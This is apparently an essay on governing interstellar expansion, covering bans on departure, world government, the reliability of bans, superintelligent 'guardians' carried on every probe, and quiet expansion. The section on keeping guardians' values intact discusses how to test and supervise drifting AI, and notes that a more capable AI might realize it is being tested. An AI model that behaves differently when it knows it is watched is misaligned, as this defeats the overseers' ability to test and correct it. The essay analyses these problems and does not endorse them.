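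The political scientist Daniel Deudney expects space colonies to produce a strong world government, because Earth would have to unite and arm itself against them (*On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, 2016). In Hanson's forecast, the government comes first and bans colonies. Deudney would rather have nations bind one another through arms control than build a world state, and arms control is easier without an outside enemy. He compares making space travel cheaper to making uranium enrichment cheaper. According to Crawford's 2022 review of Deudney's book *Dark Skies*, Deudney wants humanity to give up colonizing Mars and the asteroids for at least several centuries, though not forever.

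The reviewer, planetary scientist Ian Crawford, replies that a world government will need considerable power anyway to deal with dangers on Earth, and that colonies could belong to a federal government from the start. Messages can already cross the Solar System much faster than they could cross the United States in 1787. Crawford (2022) adds in *Brightening the Skies* that the real threat is lawlessness between societies, which people have to overcome on Earth whether or not they go into space.

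This is a good answer for Mars, which a radio signal reaches in minutes, but not for the nearest star system, where a question and its answer take more than eight years. A government persuaded by both Crawford and Hanson might therefore settle the Solar System and forbid anyone to go farther.

### Three ways to keep competition from choosing the future

A ban on departure is one answer to a broader problem. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is a historical example. Early farmers had worse diets and more disease than foragers, but farmland fed more people, so farmers tended to win fights over land. Foragers had to move, die or start farming. Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent such a future, and finds it hard to see how anyone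 could prevent it without at least one of them.

A world government could use its monopoly on force to forbid practices that give an unwanted advantage. It might form because nations gradually hand over power, or because one nation outgrows the rest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of the world economy to about 15 percent, and a similar jump could take a country from 15 percent to 95. AI systems with fixed goals could then enforce the laws indefinitely, correcting errors in their copies and restoring an earlier version if their goals began to drift.

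To enforce a ban on departure, a world government would have to notice very small projects. Launching Ivliev's 10-kilogram probe would take only about half a day's output from a large nuclear power station. A civilization with solar collectors across the Solar System could easily lose track of that much energy. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that thousands of people a year escape even from North Korea, and asked what sort of tyranny could bring that number down to zero forever. Building a starship is harder than crossing a border, but the comparison gives some idea of how strict a ban would have to be.

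The second condition is strong coordination without a central ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, stopped overfishing by dividing the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting spots, moved to the next one each day, and policed the system themselves. Rival nations or factions could similarly agree not to launch probes.

Such agreements often fail even between reasonable parties because each side knows things the other can't check, and neither can be sure the other will keep its word later. Assadi suggests that better lie detectors, deposits that a cheat would forfeit, or jointly built robots that enforce the treaty might help. But the robots would need software that both sides trust. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to write nuclear warhead inspection code that looked sound but was rigged to give false results, and the winner's program could pass off an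 object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

Fishers also have to face their neighbors the next day, while settlers who break a treaty never need to come back. A deposit deters settlers only if they care about what they leave behind, and Carlsmith's Locusts would have no reason to sign the treaty.

The third condition is a strong defensive advantage. If defenders can hold off much stronger attackers, people can live as they like without worrying about how fast others grow. The sea long protected the Andaman Islanders in this way, and they remained hunter-gatherers while farmers took over the mainland. The same advantage in space might protect a home planet that never expanded. It would give the planet's government less reason to ban colonies, but it would not stop those who left from taking the rest of the universe.

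Assadi combines the conditions into a minimum estimate. If competition decides the future whenever all three are missing, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

**P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no defensive advantage)**

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Someone who gives each condition an even chance should put the risk at 12.5 percent or more. To get it below 1 percent, they would have to give each condition almost an 80 percent chance. These figures leave out extinction and takeover by AI, and Assadi also sets aside competition with other civilizations.

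World government carries the most obvious danger, which is tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who warns that a global tyranny would have no rivals to fall behind, and its subjects would have no free countries to compare it with. It could avoid all change, which is easier than avoiding only the changes that threaten it. This might also make a tyranny better than a free government at keeping a ban on leaving in place for a very long time.

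### How long could a ban last?

A ban has to work every year, while a rebel has to succeed only once. Suppose the chance that it fails is one in a million each year. The chance that it survives for *t* years is then

**(1 − 1/1,000,000)^*t*, or about e^(−*t*/1,000,000)**

This is about 37 percent after a million years, and after a billion years it is about one in 10^434, which is effectively zero.

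| Chance of failure each year | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 37% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 99.99% | 90% |

The oldest human institutions have lasted a few thousand years, so experience can't tell us whether any of these rates is realistic.

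The calculation assumes a constant risk. If the risk started at one in a million a year and halved every 100,000 years, the ban would have an 87 percent chance of lasting forever. If it halved only every million years, the chance would be 24 percent. The ban's prospects therefore depend heavily on whether enforcement improves faster than escape gets easier. AI enforcers that correct their own errors might lower the risk, and so might schools that produced fewer would-be settlers. Better technology would increase the risk by letting smaller groups build starships.

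Hanson notes that the risk of a single failure also grows with the number of colonies and their distance from one another. If a government allowed 1,000 colonies and each had an independent one in a million chance of breaking away each year, there would be only a 37 percent chance that none broke away within 1,000 years. This favors an early and complete ban over a partial one.

A government could still catch a slow ship after it escapes. If the ship travels at 1 percent of the speed of light and has a ten-year lead, a pursuer ten times as fast can catch it in about 13 months, provided the pursuer can find it. No pursuer can catch a ship that is already traveling as fast as technology allows.

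A ban that fails after a million years only delays expansion. Assadi, discussing world governments in general, points out that a million years is about a thousandth of the time that Earth will remain habitable. But the ban could change who expands. Suppose 60 percent of people would settle space carefully if the law let them, and 1 percent would leave whatever the law said. The careful majority could send most of the probes if there were no ban, but under a ban they would stay home and the 1 percent would leave first. If the first to arrive at a star owns it, even a short lead could give the 1 percent most of the territory, so a ban that eventually fails may strengthen the selection it was meant to stop.

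### One civilization's restraint and everyone's

A ban that stopped humanity from expanding would also leave space open to other civilizations. Ćirković argues that if humanity were the first intelligent species in the Milky Way and gave up on expansion, a later one would colonize the Galaxy instead. Space would remain empty only if nearly every civilization refrained from expanding.

Suppose ten civilizations each ban departure, and each ban has a one in a billion chance of failing each year. After a billion years, each ban has a 37 percent chance of having survived, but the chance that all ten have survived is only 0.005 percent. A ban with a reasonable chance of lasting in one civilization would therefore almost certainly fail in at least one of the ten.

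Some writers use restraint to explain why we see no aliens. According to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, *Dark Skies* includes a version of this explanation in which other species either expanded and killed themselves or saw the danger and stayed home. That would work only if nearly every species did one or the other.

*Beware future filters* (Hanson, 2010) shows how demanding such explanations are. We can see more than 10^20 stars that are billions of years old, and none has produced a visible interstellar civilization. The filter, meaning all the obstacles between a lifeless star and such a civilization, must therefore let through fewer than about one star in 10^20. If at least a tenth of this filter, on a logarithmic scale, still lies ahead of us, our chance of starting a wave of settlement is below one in 100. For restraint alone to explain odds that low, we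 would have to be more than 99 percent likely to try to stop expansion forever and to succeed.

The odds would be better if the bans weren't independent. One early civilization might impose its ban on all the others, as in Hanson's speculation about UFOs. But that civilization would need agents near every inhabited star, so it would itself have to spread through space and keep those agents loyal.

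### Would expansionists stop themselves?

Other explanations don't require a world government. Sagan and Newman argued in 1983 that a civilization with apocalyptic weapons can last only if almost all its states and individuals have learned to live with others in mutual respect. If so, any civilization old enough to settle much of the Galaxy would be among the least likely to want an empire.

But an expansionist civilization needs to survive only until its first probes leave. If it takes 500 years to get from apocalyptic weapons to starships, and aggressive civilizations have a 1 percent chance of destroying themselves each year, about 0.7 percent of them would survive long enough to launch. Peaceful civilizations might expand too, since they could want more stars without wanting to conquer anyone.

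In 2009, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum proposed a "sustainability solution", in which civilizations that keep expanding undermine the resources they depend on. Depleting resources is a serious problem for a society confined to one planet, but less of an obstacle to a wave of settlers like the one in Hanson's model, where colonies send out successors before their easily used material runs out. The region behind the frontier could collapse while the frontier kept moving. Resource limits would prevent expansion only if they caused civilizations to collapse before launching anything, or if most colonies failed before sending out a successful probe.

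Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett suggested in 2022 that civilizations either collapse or deliberately turn to a steady state that rules out expansion across space. A civilization might well choose stability over growth, but every faction and every later generation would have to keep to that choice, or someone would have to enforce it, which raises the same problem as a ban on departure. A stable economy at home also doesn't rule out probes. If a few hours of sunlight can power the launches, as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate, the economy need not grow afterward.

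All three arguments may well describe what happens to most civilizations. But if some civilizations can overcome these obstacles, there will just be fewer expanders, each with more room. Suppose one civilization arises in every galaxy, and war, exhaustion or contentment stops all but one in a million. There would still be one expander for every million galaxies, which is within the range that Hanson and colleagues estimate for grabby civilizations. Those expanders could eventually hold nearly everything, even if we can't see any of them yet.

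To leave most of space unclaimed, the obstacles would have to stop far more than that. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a single civilization starting now could reach about 4 billion galaxies, so the obstacles would have to let through fewer than about one civilization in 4 billion. If the top speed were half the speed of light, the threshold would be about one in 100 million. A technology that destroyed every civilization that discovered it might stop that many, if every civilization discovered it before building starships. We can't rule this out, but nobody has shown that such a technology exists.

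## Expansion under rules carried by every probe

A ban on departure has to stop everyone who wants to leave. A milder rule would let people leave as long as every probe carried a guardian to police the settlement it founds. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a superintelligent AI that would enforce a few rules in each star system and otherwise leave the settlers alone. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its citizens. Forethought took the idea from a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and notes that others had thought of it before.

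### Why distance defeats ordinary government

Governments on Earth mostly enforce the law after someone has broken it, which works only if they hear about the crime soon and can get there. Forethought cites an observation by Kevin Kohler that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly as long as ships took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. Light travels a quarter of a light-year in three months, and the nearest star system is about 17 times as far away. Nobody knows how quickly authority weakens beyond that, so a patient government might still manage a few nearby colonies. It would have no chance between galaxies, because if one settlement conquered another galaxy, the neighbors might need millions of years to find out and prepare a response. Each neighbor would also rather strengthen its own defenses and let somebody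 else deal with the aggressor.

In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) ask what happens when police chase criminals through space, or when a powerful group tries to restrain a weaker one. They expect competing groups either to flee at a large fraction of the speed of light or to expand in large numbers and claim as many resources as they can.

Pursuers that are only slightly faster gain very slowly. Suppose the fugitives leave at 99 percent of the speed of light and the police follow ten years later at 99.9 percent. The police catch up after 1,100 years, about 1,100 light-years from home, and only if the fugitives haven't stopped at any star on the way. Launching many probes also helps the fugitives. If they launch 500 and the police have a 99 percent chance of catching each one, about five get away. Putting a guardian on board every probe removes the need for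 a chase.

### What one settlement could do to the rest

Forethought calls a future of fully independent settlements "galactic anarchy" and accepts that it could be free of conquest if defenders have the advantage. But a single settlement could still race for unclaimed stars, which would waste resources and help Locust-like values spread. It could also set off a disaster that destroyed everyone else, or create suffering on an enormous scale, which the defenders' advantage would make it hard for others to stop.

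Trade would also be harder. Suppose someone on Earth and someone in the Andromeda galaxy each promise to spend some resources on what the other values. If the Andromedan cheats, the partner on Earth keeps spending resources for more than two million years before finding out.

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) disputes the common view that settling other stars makes a civilization safer. Settling other stars helps against local disasters such as asteroid impacts, nuclear wars and supernovas, but not against disasters that spread by themselves, such as self-replicating machines programmed to destroy civilizations, strange matter that converts ordinary matter on contact, or vacuum decay. Each new settlement is one more place where somebody could start one of these, by accident or on purpose.

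Suppose the chance of such a disaster is one in a billion per star system per century. Over a million years, a civilization with one star system has a one in 100,000 chance of causing one. With 100 million independent systems, the chance is 63 percent within 1,000 years. Stone's follow-up, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, quotes a similar calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which a civilization with 100 billion settled systems faces as much of this risk every century as a single system would in 100 billion centuries.

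The arithmetic is sound, but the disasters may be impossible. In the first post, Stone guesses a probability for each of ten threats. If the threats were independent, there would be a more than 99 percent chance that at least one is real and could end a galactic civilization. They are not independent, because the list includes superintelligence and hostile aliens, which might need one of the other threats as a weapon. In the follow-up, Stone puts the chance that such threats are real and deadly enough at 20 to 70 percent, "depending on the day". Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that anyone with the most advanced technology possible could deliberately trigger vacuum decay.

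The argument also assumes that the settlements make their decisions independently. Stone considers this one of the best reasons to doubt it. If advanced civilizations tend to agree on what matters, or just agree that nobody should risk destroying the universe, each additional one adds much less danger.

Stone concludes that a system of government has to be in place before the first expedition that could start a chain of settlements, and remarks that three of the requirements for it basically describe God. The government would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers, be impossible to overthrow or avoid, know every route to disaster, see anyone who took one, have the power to stop them, and deal with any aliens it met.

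A reader objected that humanity will almost certainly build a superintelligence before it has an interstellar civilization, so the settled region would be under control anyway. Stone agreed that superintelligence would come before an interstellar civilization, but said the first expedition might leave earlier still, once AI had made starships possible. A slow early ship would matter less, because a later one carrying the guardian could overtake it, though the early ship's passengers might not want the guardian.

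### What the guardian would enforce

Forethought's guardian would have overwhelming power in its settlement. It would monitor large industrial sites, check how people used their computers, and make sure that any new superintelligence either shared its goals or couldn't interfere with it. It would stop settlers from seizing other people's stars, building anything that could destroy the universe, or creating astronomical suffering. No probe fast enough to win a race could leave without a copy of the guardian, and every probe would have to obey rules against wasteful racing. Settlers who wanted to trade over long distances could ask the guardians at both ends to enforce their contracts. Forethought is less sure whether guardians should also collect taxes for projects such as defense against aliens.

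The settlers would decide everything else, and some of them would decide badly. *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* argues that the harsh environment and isolation of space will encourage despotism. A guardian with such a narrow job would presumably leave an ordinary despot in power.

The guardian would not need permission from home, because it would carry both the rules and the means to enforce them. The home civilization could still send changes, for example if it voted to add a prohibition or discovered a new way to destroy the universe. But a message would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and the expansion of space will eventually prevent any message from reaching the most distant settlements. Forethought expects that warnings about new dangers won't be necessary, since scientists should have discovered nearly all of them before anyone leaves.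 It is harder to see how a civilization could settle its moral views for good before then.

Forethought suggests the guardians could switch themselves off once every reachable star system has settlers and the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another, since a disaster in one region then couldn't spread to the next. Most lives may come after that point, in which case only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But once the guardians were off, nothing would stop a settlement from creating suffering in its own region.

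Stone's follow-up considers milder arrangements. Each settlement could accept a limit on its resources below what it would need to cause a disaster, and neighbors could act together against any that exceeded it. But with billions of settlements, some would probably ignore the limit and pool their resources. Jacob Watts, whom Stone quotes, suggests a monitor with little power that would delete all irrelevant data and raise an alarm if someone started building something dangerous. This would be less intrusive, but if the nearest help were five light-years away, the alarm and response would together take more than ten years, so the monitor would work only against slow projects.

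### Keeping the rules intact

Forethought asks for "100% reliability", defined in a footnote as an expected number of failures far below one across all settlements and the whole future. Earlier arguments were weak on whether any institution could last that long. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky wrote in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that no in-depth technical report supported the idea of societies staying stable for billions of years.

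*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Artificial general intelligence here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

The simplest way to protect stored rules is to keep several copies and follow the majority. Suppose each copy has a chance *p* of becoming corrupt in a given year, and the copies fail independently. A majority of three is corrupt only if at least two copies are. The chance of that is

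**3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or about 3*p*² when *p* is small**

If *p* is one in a million, the vote fails about three times in a trillion.

The guardian also has to find and replace corrupt copies promptly. If the three copies went unrepaired for a million years, each would have a 63 percent chance of being corrupt, and there would be a 69 percent chance that at least two were. The vote would then be less reliable than a single copy.

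Forethought imagines billions of galaxies, each with millions of settled star systems. Four billion galaxies with a million systems each would need 4 × 10^15 guardians. The table shows how many copies each guardian would have to carry if it compared and repaired them every year.

| Copies in each guardian | Chance per year that a majority is corrupt | Expected failures among all guardians in a billion years |
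|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 4 × 10^18 |
| 3 | 3 in a trillion | 12 trillion |
| 5 | 1 in 10^17 | 40 million |
| 7 | 3.5 in 10^23 | 140 |
| 9 | 1.3 in 10^28 | 0.0005 |

Three copies would be far too few for so many guardians, but nine would be enough. Finnveden and colleagues point out that modern error-correcting codes need much less extra storage than whole copies. Computers can protect calculations in a similar way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common result.

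All of this depends on the copies failing independently. If some event had a one in a billion chance each year of corrupting every copy at once, it would be more than 300 times as likely as a failure of the three-way vote, and adding copies wouldn't make it less likely. Keeping the copies far apart would prevent a single meteor from hitting them all.

### What a vote can't catch

Distance between probes would not protect them from a mistake in the original design. Every copy would contain the mistake, so a vote among the copies would not catch it. Forethought admits that identical guardians would share every bug, which is especially dangerous because each guardian could overpower its settlement.

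Using different designs would make it less likely that all the guardians failed, but more likely that at least one did. Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw. With a single design, there is a 1 percent chance that every settlement has a flawed guardian. With 100 independent designs, the guardians would almost certainly never all fail, but there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one design was flawed, and one settlement is enough to start vacuum decay. It might be better to put three different designs on every probe and follow the majority output. If their flaws were independent, the chance that two or more had one would be only 0.03 percent, but engineers who learned from the same textbooks might well make the same mistakes.

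The meaning of a rule can also change even if none of its bits do. The guardian has to learn about the settlement it polices. If its goals were in a separate file that learning never altered, error correction might be nearly enough to preserve them. But human values seem to be spread over many habits and intuitions that experience can alter, and an AI's values might be too. For example, if the rules forbid astronomical suffering and settlers create a kind of mind that nobody had imagined, two guardians with identical rules might study it and disagree about whether it suffers.

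Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting several stored copies of the original AI as judges and presenting the case to each in a different order. If their verdicts depend on the order, the institution knows that its values don't settle the case or that its judges have drifted. The institution could also reset its working AIs often, test them in simulated crises and have less experienced copies supervise those that have learned more. A very cautious institution could refuse to consider any argument that might change its values, which would mean giving up on progress in philosophy.

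They think it more likely than not that such methods could eliminate nearly all unwanted drift, but they are less sure of this than of the ability to store data. Their analysis focuses on AI of roughly human ability, whereas Forethought's guardian must be superintelligent to keep control of a settlement that may have its own superintelligences. Tests work best when the testers are at least as capable as the AI they are testing, because a more capable AI might realize it was being tested. Copies of the guardian could test one another, but only if most of them were already trustworthy.

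Error-correcting codes are designed to correct accidental errors, but some settlers would deliberately try to corrupt a majority of the copies. Forethought's main answer is to give the guardian enough power to stop them. If the rules can be changed by a vote, settlers could also forge one, and a guardian in Andromeda would have to wait five million years to check with Earth. Even a genuine vote could bring back the selection that the guardians were supposed to prevent, if the groups that multiplied fastest came to outnumber everyone else and voted to allow racing.

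### Which selection the guardians would stop

If the guardians worked, they would stop most of the selection for faster expansion within a civilization. The settlers' values could keep changing, but a colony that came to value expansion couldn't launch probes faster or more wastefully than the rules allowed. Selection for other traits, such as a preference for large families, could continue inside each star system.

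Each new guardian would have to inherit its values almost perfectly, because a failure could spread. A colony in Shulman's contest gained practically no speed by losing its instructions to create happy lives, but a colony that lost its guardian could gain a lot. Suppose guarded probes travel at 90 percent of the speed of light, and a rogue colony a million light-years behind the frontier starts launching probes at 99 percent. The faster probes would catch up with the frontier after about 11 million years and, unless guardians along the way stopped them, build a lead of about 100 million years over the next billion light-years. A rogue colony would have much less to gain if the rules allowed nearly the highest possible speed.

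The scheme still needs a ban on unguarded departures, and this ban could fail like any other. But it only has to hold until guarded probes have claimed the space around home. Finnveden and colleagues note that anyone who escaped after that would probably not be a threat.

Guardians would not stop selection between civilizations, because they would have no authority over aliens. How much territory a civilization lost by following their rules would depend mostly on the speed limit. If two civilizations started expanding at the same time and never met, one that kept its probes to 99 percent of the speed of light would eventually fill about 97 percent as much space as one whose probes traveled at 99.9 percent. With a limit of 90 percent, it would fill about a quarter less space than the faster civilization.

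Aliens could also trigger the disasters that the guardians were meant to prevent. Stone's follow-up concludes that the case for expanding quickly is stronger if aliens exist, because a small and cautious civilization would leave others to manage these dangers.

### The cost of bad rules

A mistake in the rules would spread as far as the probes did. *The most important thing we'll ever do* points out that people owned slaves, beat children and oppressed women for much of history, and argues that we are probably making comparable mistakes now, which settlers could copy irreversibly throughout the universe. For example, if the rules failed to recognize that some digital minds suffer, guardians everywhere might protect the property rights of those minds' owners and do nothing for the minds.

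Forethought admits that rules that cover too much and are too hard to change could end moral progress, and that dangerous groups will get around or rewrite rules that cover too little or are too easy to change. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the guardians would enforce only the narrow code, because a system that can detect superweapons can also be used to find dissidents.

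It therefore recommends thinking carefully before settling on the final rules. With no rivals nearby, a million-year wait loses only about 0.3 percent of the territory within a billion light-years. Bad rules might destroy half the value of the future, so the wait could be worth it even if it made them only 0.6 percentage points less likely. The greater risk of waiting is that somebody leaves without a guardian. A ban with a one in a million chance of failing each year would probably fail within a million years, but has only a 1 percent chance of failing within 10,000. Unless the ban is much more reliable than that, a civilization would do better to spend thousands of years on the rules than millions.

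*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a guardian on Earth that could protect this period. It would prevent wars between countries and stop anyone from claiming space too early. The post compares an early claim to an imaginary treaty of 1700 that gave England the Milky Way beyond Earth in exchange for parts of Canada. Nobody today would consider such a treaty binding. The major powers could change the guardian's duties or retire it by consensus. The post warns against naming today's powers in the rules, because they might not matter in 100 years. A commenter thought it would be hard to decide who would get the unclaimed resources of space if negotiations failed and war was no longer possible.

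A reader of the forum version of *A nightwatchman on every probe* thought people should experiment as well as reflect. They could increase everyone's resources tenfold, see what went wrong, and repeat this until they were using the Sun's full output. This would reveal many problems while people could still correct them, but not those that arise only when a settlement is too far away for anyone at home to help.

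## Fast expansion that leaves no visible trace

A guardian on every probe could also make settlers keep their stars looking untouched. The five premises of the selection argument allow this, because none of them is about what a settled region looks like. But a grabby civilization, by definition, visibly changes its territory and keeps new civilizations from arising there.

Friederich and Wenmackers (2023), in *The future of intelligence in the Universe*, treat these properties separately.

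| Property | Meaning | Does selection favor it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Keeps expanding at close to the highest possible speed | Yes |
| Lasting | Survives at least until it meets another fast civilization | Yes |
| Visible | Clearly changes the look of its territory | Disputed |
| Suppressive | Lets no new civilization arise in its territory | Disputed |

They accept that civilizations that are both fast and lasting, if there are any, will hold most of the space unless the others are vastly more numerous. But the grabby model requires all four properties and a particular pattern in when civilizations arise. If each of these five assumptions had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only 33 percent.

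Hanson and colleagues also argue for suppression from how early we appeared. They calculate that more than 99 percent of advanced life should appear after today, unless its evolution takes fewer than three hard steps and planets stay habitable for less than 50 billion years. Our early arrival would be less surprising if expanders will soon fill the universe and stop anyone else from arising. Friederich and Wenmackers compare this to the Doomsday argument, which infers that humanity will end soon because we would otherwise be surprisingly early in its history. They point out that similar reasoning supports the opposite conclusion, since most observers in a universe full of grabby civilizations would live inside one, and we don't. Even if the original argument works, it shows only that expanders block newcomers, which they might do without visibly changing anything.

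### Does fast expansion need visible engineering?

Hanson and colleagues expect settlers who harness resources to change how a region looks, though they admit that such tendencies are "hardly iron laws of nature". Friederich and Wenmackers reply that large structures take time to build and might slow expansion. Starlight may not be the best energy source either. Small probes could run on fission, fusion or antimatter, with fuel from planets, their atmospheres or the solar wind.

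Even settlers who rely on starlight could use very little of it. A swarm that caught a millionth of the sunlight could power Armstrong and Sandberg's launches at 99 percent of the speed of light in about 260 years, compared with 2.3 hours for a full swarm. It would need a millionth as much material, roughly an asteroid 60 kilometers wide, and the Sun would look normal from another galaxy. Without rivals close to home, settlers who waited this long at each of three successive stages would lose about 0.0002 percent of the volume of a sphere with a radius of a billion light-years.

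Settlers who travel in short hops are less free to hide, because the speed of the settlement wave depends on how quickly each colony grows. A colony that avoided attention by using fewer resources would fall behind. Even so, Hanson's 1998 model suggests that the region behind such a wave could look empty.

A civilization's reasons for expanding might also lead it to make visible changes. One that wanted to turn as much matter as possible into happy digital minds would transform every galaxy it reached. Friederich and Wenmackers consider this argument even more speculative than the one from energy, since a civilization could also expand out of curiosity, to dominate others or to detect threats early. AI systems could differ in the same way, since an AI that calculates digits of pi has a use for every star, while one that preserves a book does not.

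### Coexistence or exclusion?

Friederich and Wenmackers also suggest that selection might favor staying inconspicuous. A civilization that wants to keep expanding will eventually meet others that want the same, and it can try to eliminate them or share space with them. Because sharing can benefit both sides, Friederich and Wenmackers conjecture that the civilizations that end up occupying the most space seek coexistence, at least with others who seem willing. Such civilizations would have reasons to change little in the regions they occupy. Heavy engineering could make a region useless to partners, attract more advanced rivals, make its builders look like monopolists and give enemies time to prepare.

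One difficulty is that a civilization can be present in a region without owning its resources. Suppose two equal civilizations meet, each holding half of a region. If they keep each other out, each has 50 percent of the starlight. If both open their borders, each can live anywhere, but there is no more starlight than before, so each still gets about half. If only one opens its half and they divide that half equally, the open civilization ends up with 25 percent and the closed one with 75 percent.

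A civilization that shares only with those who share back avoids this loss. But unless sharing produces something extra, such as useful knowledge, it does no better than a civilization that excludes everyone. It also has to recognize cheats, which is hard when a message takes millions of years to reach the next galaxy.

In *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation*, Starling and Forgan (2013) simulated a related contest between civilizations ranging from mutualists, who benefit their home planets, to parasites, who exhaust them. When nobody could travel between stars, extreme mutualists outnumbered extreme parasites by about five to one, because parasites tended to destroy themselves. When civilizations could travel at up to one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, parasites became the most common type. At one thousandth, parasites dominated, and the mutualists'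 peak numbers fell to a third.

Settlers racing for galaxies would travel hundreds of times faster than that, which seems to count against the coexistence conjecture. But the simulation is weak evidence, because Starling and Forgan let only parasites travel between stars and made the most parasitic ones the fastest. They also modeled how civilizations treat their planets, which may have little to do with how civilizations treat one another.

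Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, gives another reason why selection might favor inconspicuous species. Inhabited planets are probably far apart and hard to find, so predators would mostly notice species that advertise themselves. The survivors would tend to be inconspicuous, whether from caution or lack of ambition. But Kent notes that if a conspicuous civilization suddenly goes dark, others may infer that someone attacked it and look for the attacker. If the risk of being found deters attackers, the conspicuous civilization is safe after all. Kent therefore claims only that selection might make conspicuous species much rarer. The argument fits species that stay at home better than expanders, because expanders could hardly hide a million galaxies from rivals with probes at every star.

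### Would a quiet expander lose to a loud one?

A loud civilization doesn't arrive any sooner than a quiet one if both travel at the highest possible speed, but it has far more energy when they meet. A quiet civilization that used 1 percent of its starlight could face an attacker with 100 times as much energy. Jordan Stone guessed that a defender could hold out against an attacker with five times its own energy.

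A quiet civilization's best protection is that it can see a loud one coming. Suppose the loud civilization started 100 million light-years away, expands at 99 percent of the speed of light and took 100,000 years to surround the stars of its home galaxy with collectors. The quiet civilization would have roughly 900,000 years of warning. If a swarm of collectors takes only decades to build, the quiet civilization could catch up in time, but it would have to become loud itself.

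Factions within a quiet civilization would also be tempted to use more energy. A star gives off about two billion times as much light as a planet like Earth receives, so any group that broke the rule could become far richer than its neighbors. A civilization would probably need something like Forethought's guardians to prevent this. But a few violations wouldn't make the civilization loud. If one star system in 1,000 captured all its star's light, the galaxy would dim by about 0.1 percent, and distant astronomers would probably not notice.

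### The quiet expansion filter

Ivliev, who calculated the energy needed to launch a 10-kilogram probe, expects quiet expansion for a different reason. The argument depends on a threshold called autonomous AI-cosmoindustry, which a civilization crosses when AI can run and extend its industry beyond the home planet with little help from biological beings. Crossing it requires AI that can plan over long periods, robots that build and repair, the ability to use local materials, factories for critical parts, computers that last for centuries and a way to send probes to nearby stars. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from crossing it.

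After that, some expansion becomes so cheap that Ivliev doubts every civilization would refuse it. Even a civilization with no desire for an empire might want backups in case of disaster. Ivliev argues that it should send them if

**pV > c**

Here *p* is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilization without backups, *V* is the value the civilization places on its survival and knowledge, and *c* is the cost of the backups. If *p* were one in 1,000, backups would be worth up to a thousandth of *V*. The formula leaves out any danger from the probes, which wouldn't be worth sending if they created as much risk as they removed. Ivliev proposes limiting how much the probes can copy themselves and monitoring them continually.

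Ivliev classifies expansion by whether living beings or machines do it and whether it is loud or quiet. The human-style empires of science fiction are biological and loud. Machines that harvest the energy of a whole galaxy are also loud. Ivliev expects successful expanders to be quiet machines, which hibernate for long periods, communicate rarely and use little local material.

In one scenario, a civilization launches one probe a year for 10,000 years, enough to send one to every star system within 100 light-years. If each successful probe builds two or three more, there could be up to a billion within a few million years, which is still at most one for every 100 stars in the Milky Way. The probes travel at 1 percent of the speed of light, so a faster rival would reach nearly every other galaxy first. Expansion this limited would be hard to detect, but selection for speed wouldn't favor it.

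The "filter" is whatever keeps civilizations from crossing the threshold. Ivliev argues that if an old, stable civilization within reach of the Solar System had crossed it, at least a few quiet probes should be here by now. We haven't found any, so there was probably no such civilization.

A survey of infrared data found no obvious galaxy in which a civilization had turned most of the starlight into waste heat, but this is evidence only against loud expanders. To find quiet ones, Ivliev recommends searching the Moon, asteroids and stable orbits, where an inactive probe could last a very long time.

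Such searches are still underdeveloped, so the lack of discoveries is weak evidence too. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an alien probe is somewhere in the Solar System. If a search with a 1 percent chance of detecting it found nothing, the probability would fall only to 49.7 percent. If the search had a 90 percent chance of detecting it, the probability would fall to 9 percent.

### What an empty sky can rule out

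Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, ask what we could learn by searching for expanders in other galaxies. Their model assumes that expanders fully harness every galaxy they reach. Of all the expanders that started long enough ago for their light to have reached us, a share *v*³ would already have arrived here, where *v* is their speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The share that we could see before they arrived is therefore

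**1 − *v*³**

This is 87.5 percent at half the speed of light, but only 3 percent at 99 percent of light speed. The table assumes that an average of ten expanders would have started within view, and that a survey detects every loud one.

| Speed | Average number visible before arrival if all are loud | Chance of seeing none if all are loud | Chance of seeing none if one in ten is loud |
|---|---|---|---|
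| 0.5c | 8.8 | 0.02% | 42% |
| 0.9c | 2.7 | 7% | 76% |
| 0.99c | 0.3 | 74% | 97% |

An empty sky is therefore strong evidence against a universe with many slow, loud expanders, but much weaker evidence against fast or quiet ones. Distance makes subtle changes even harder to notice. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, cites Olson's estimate that such civilizations would be about a billion light-years away.

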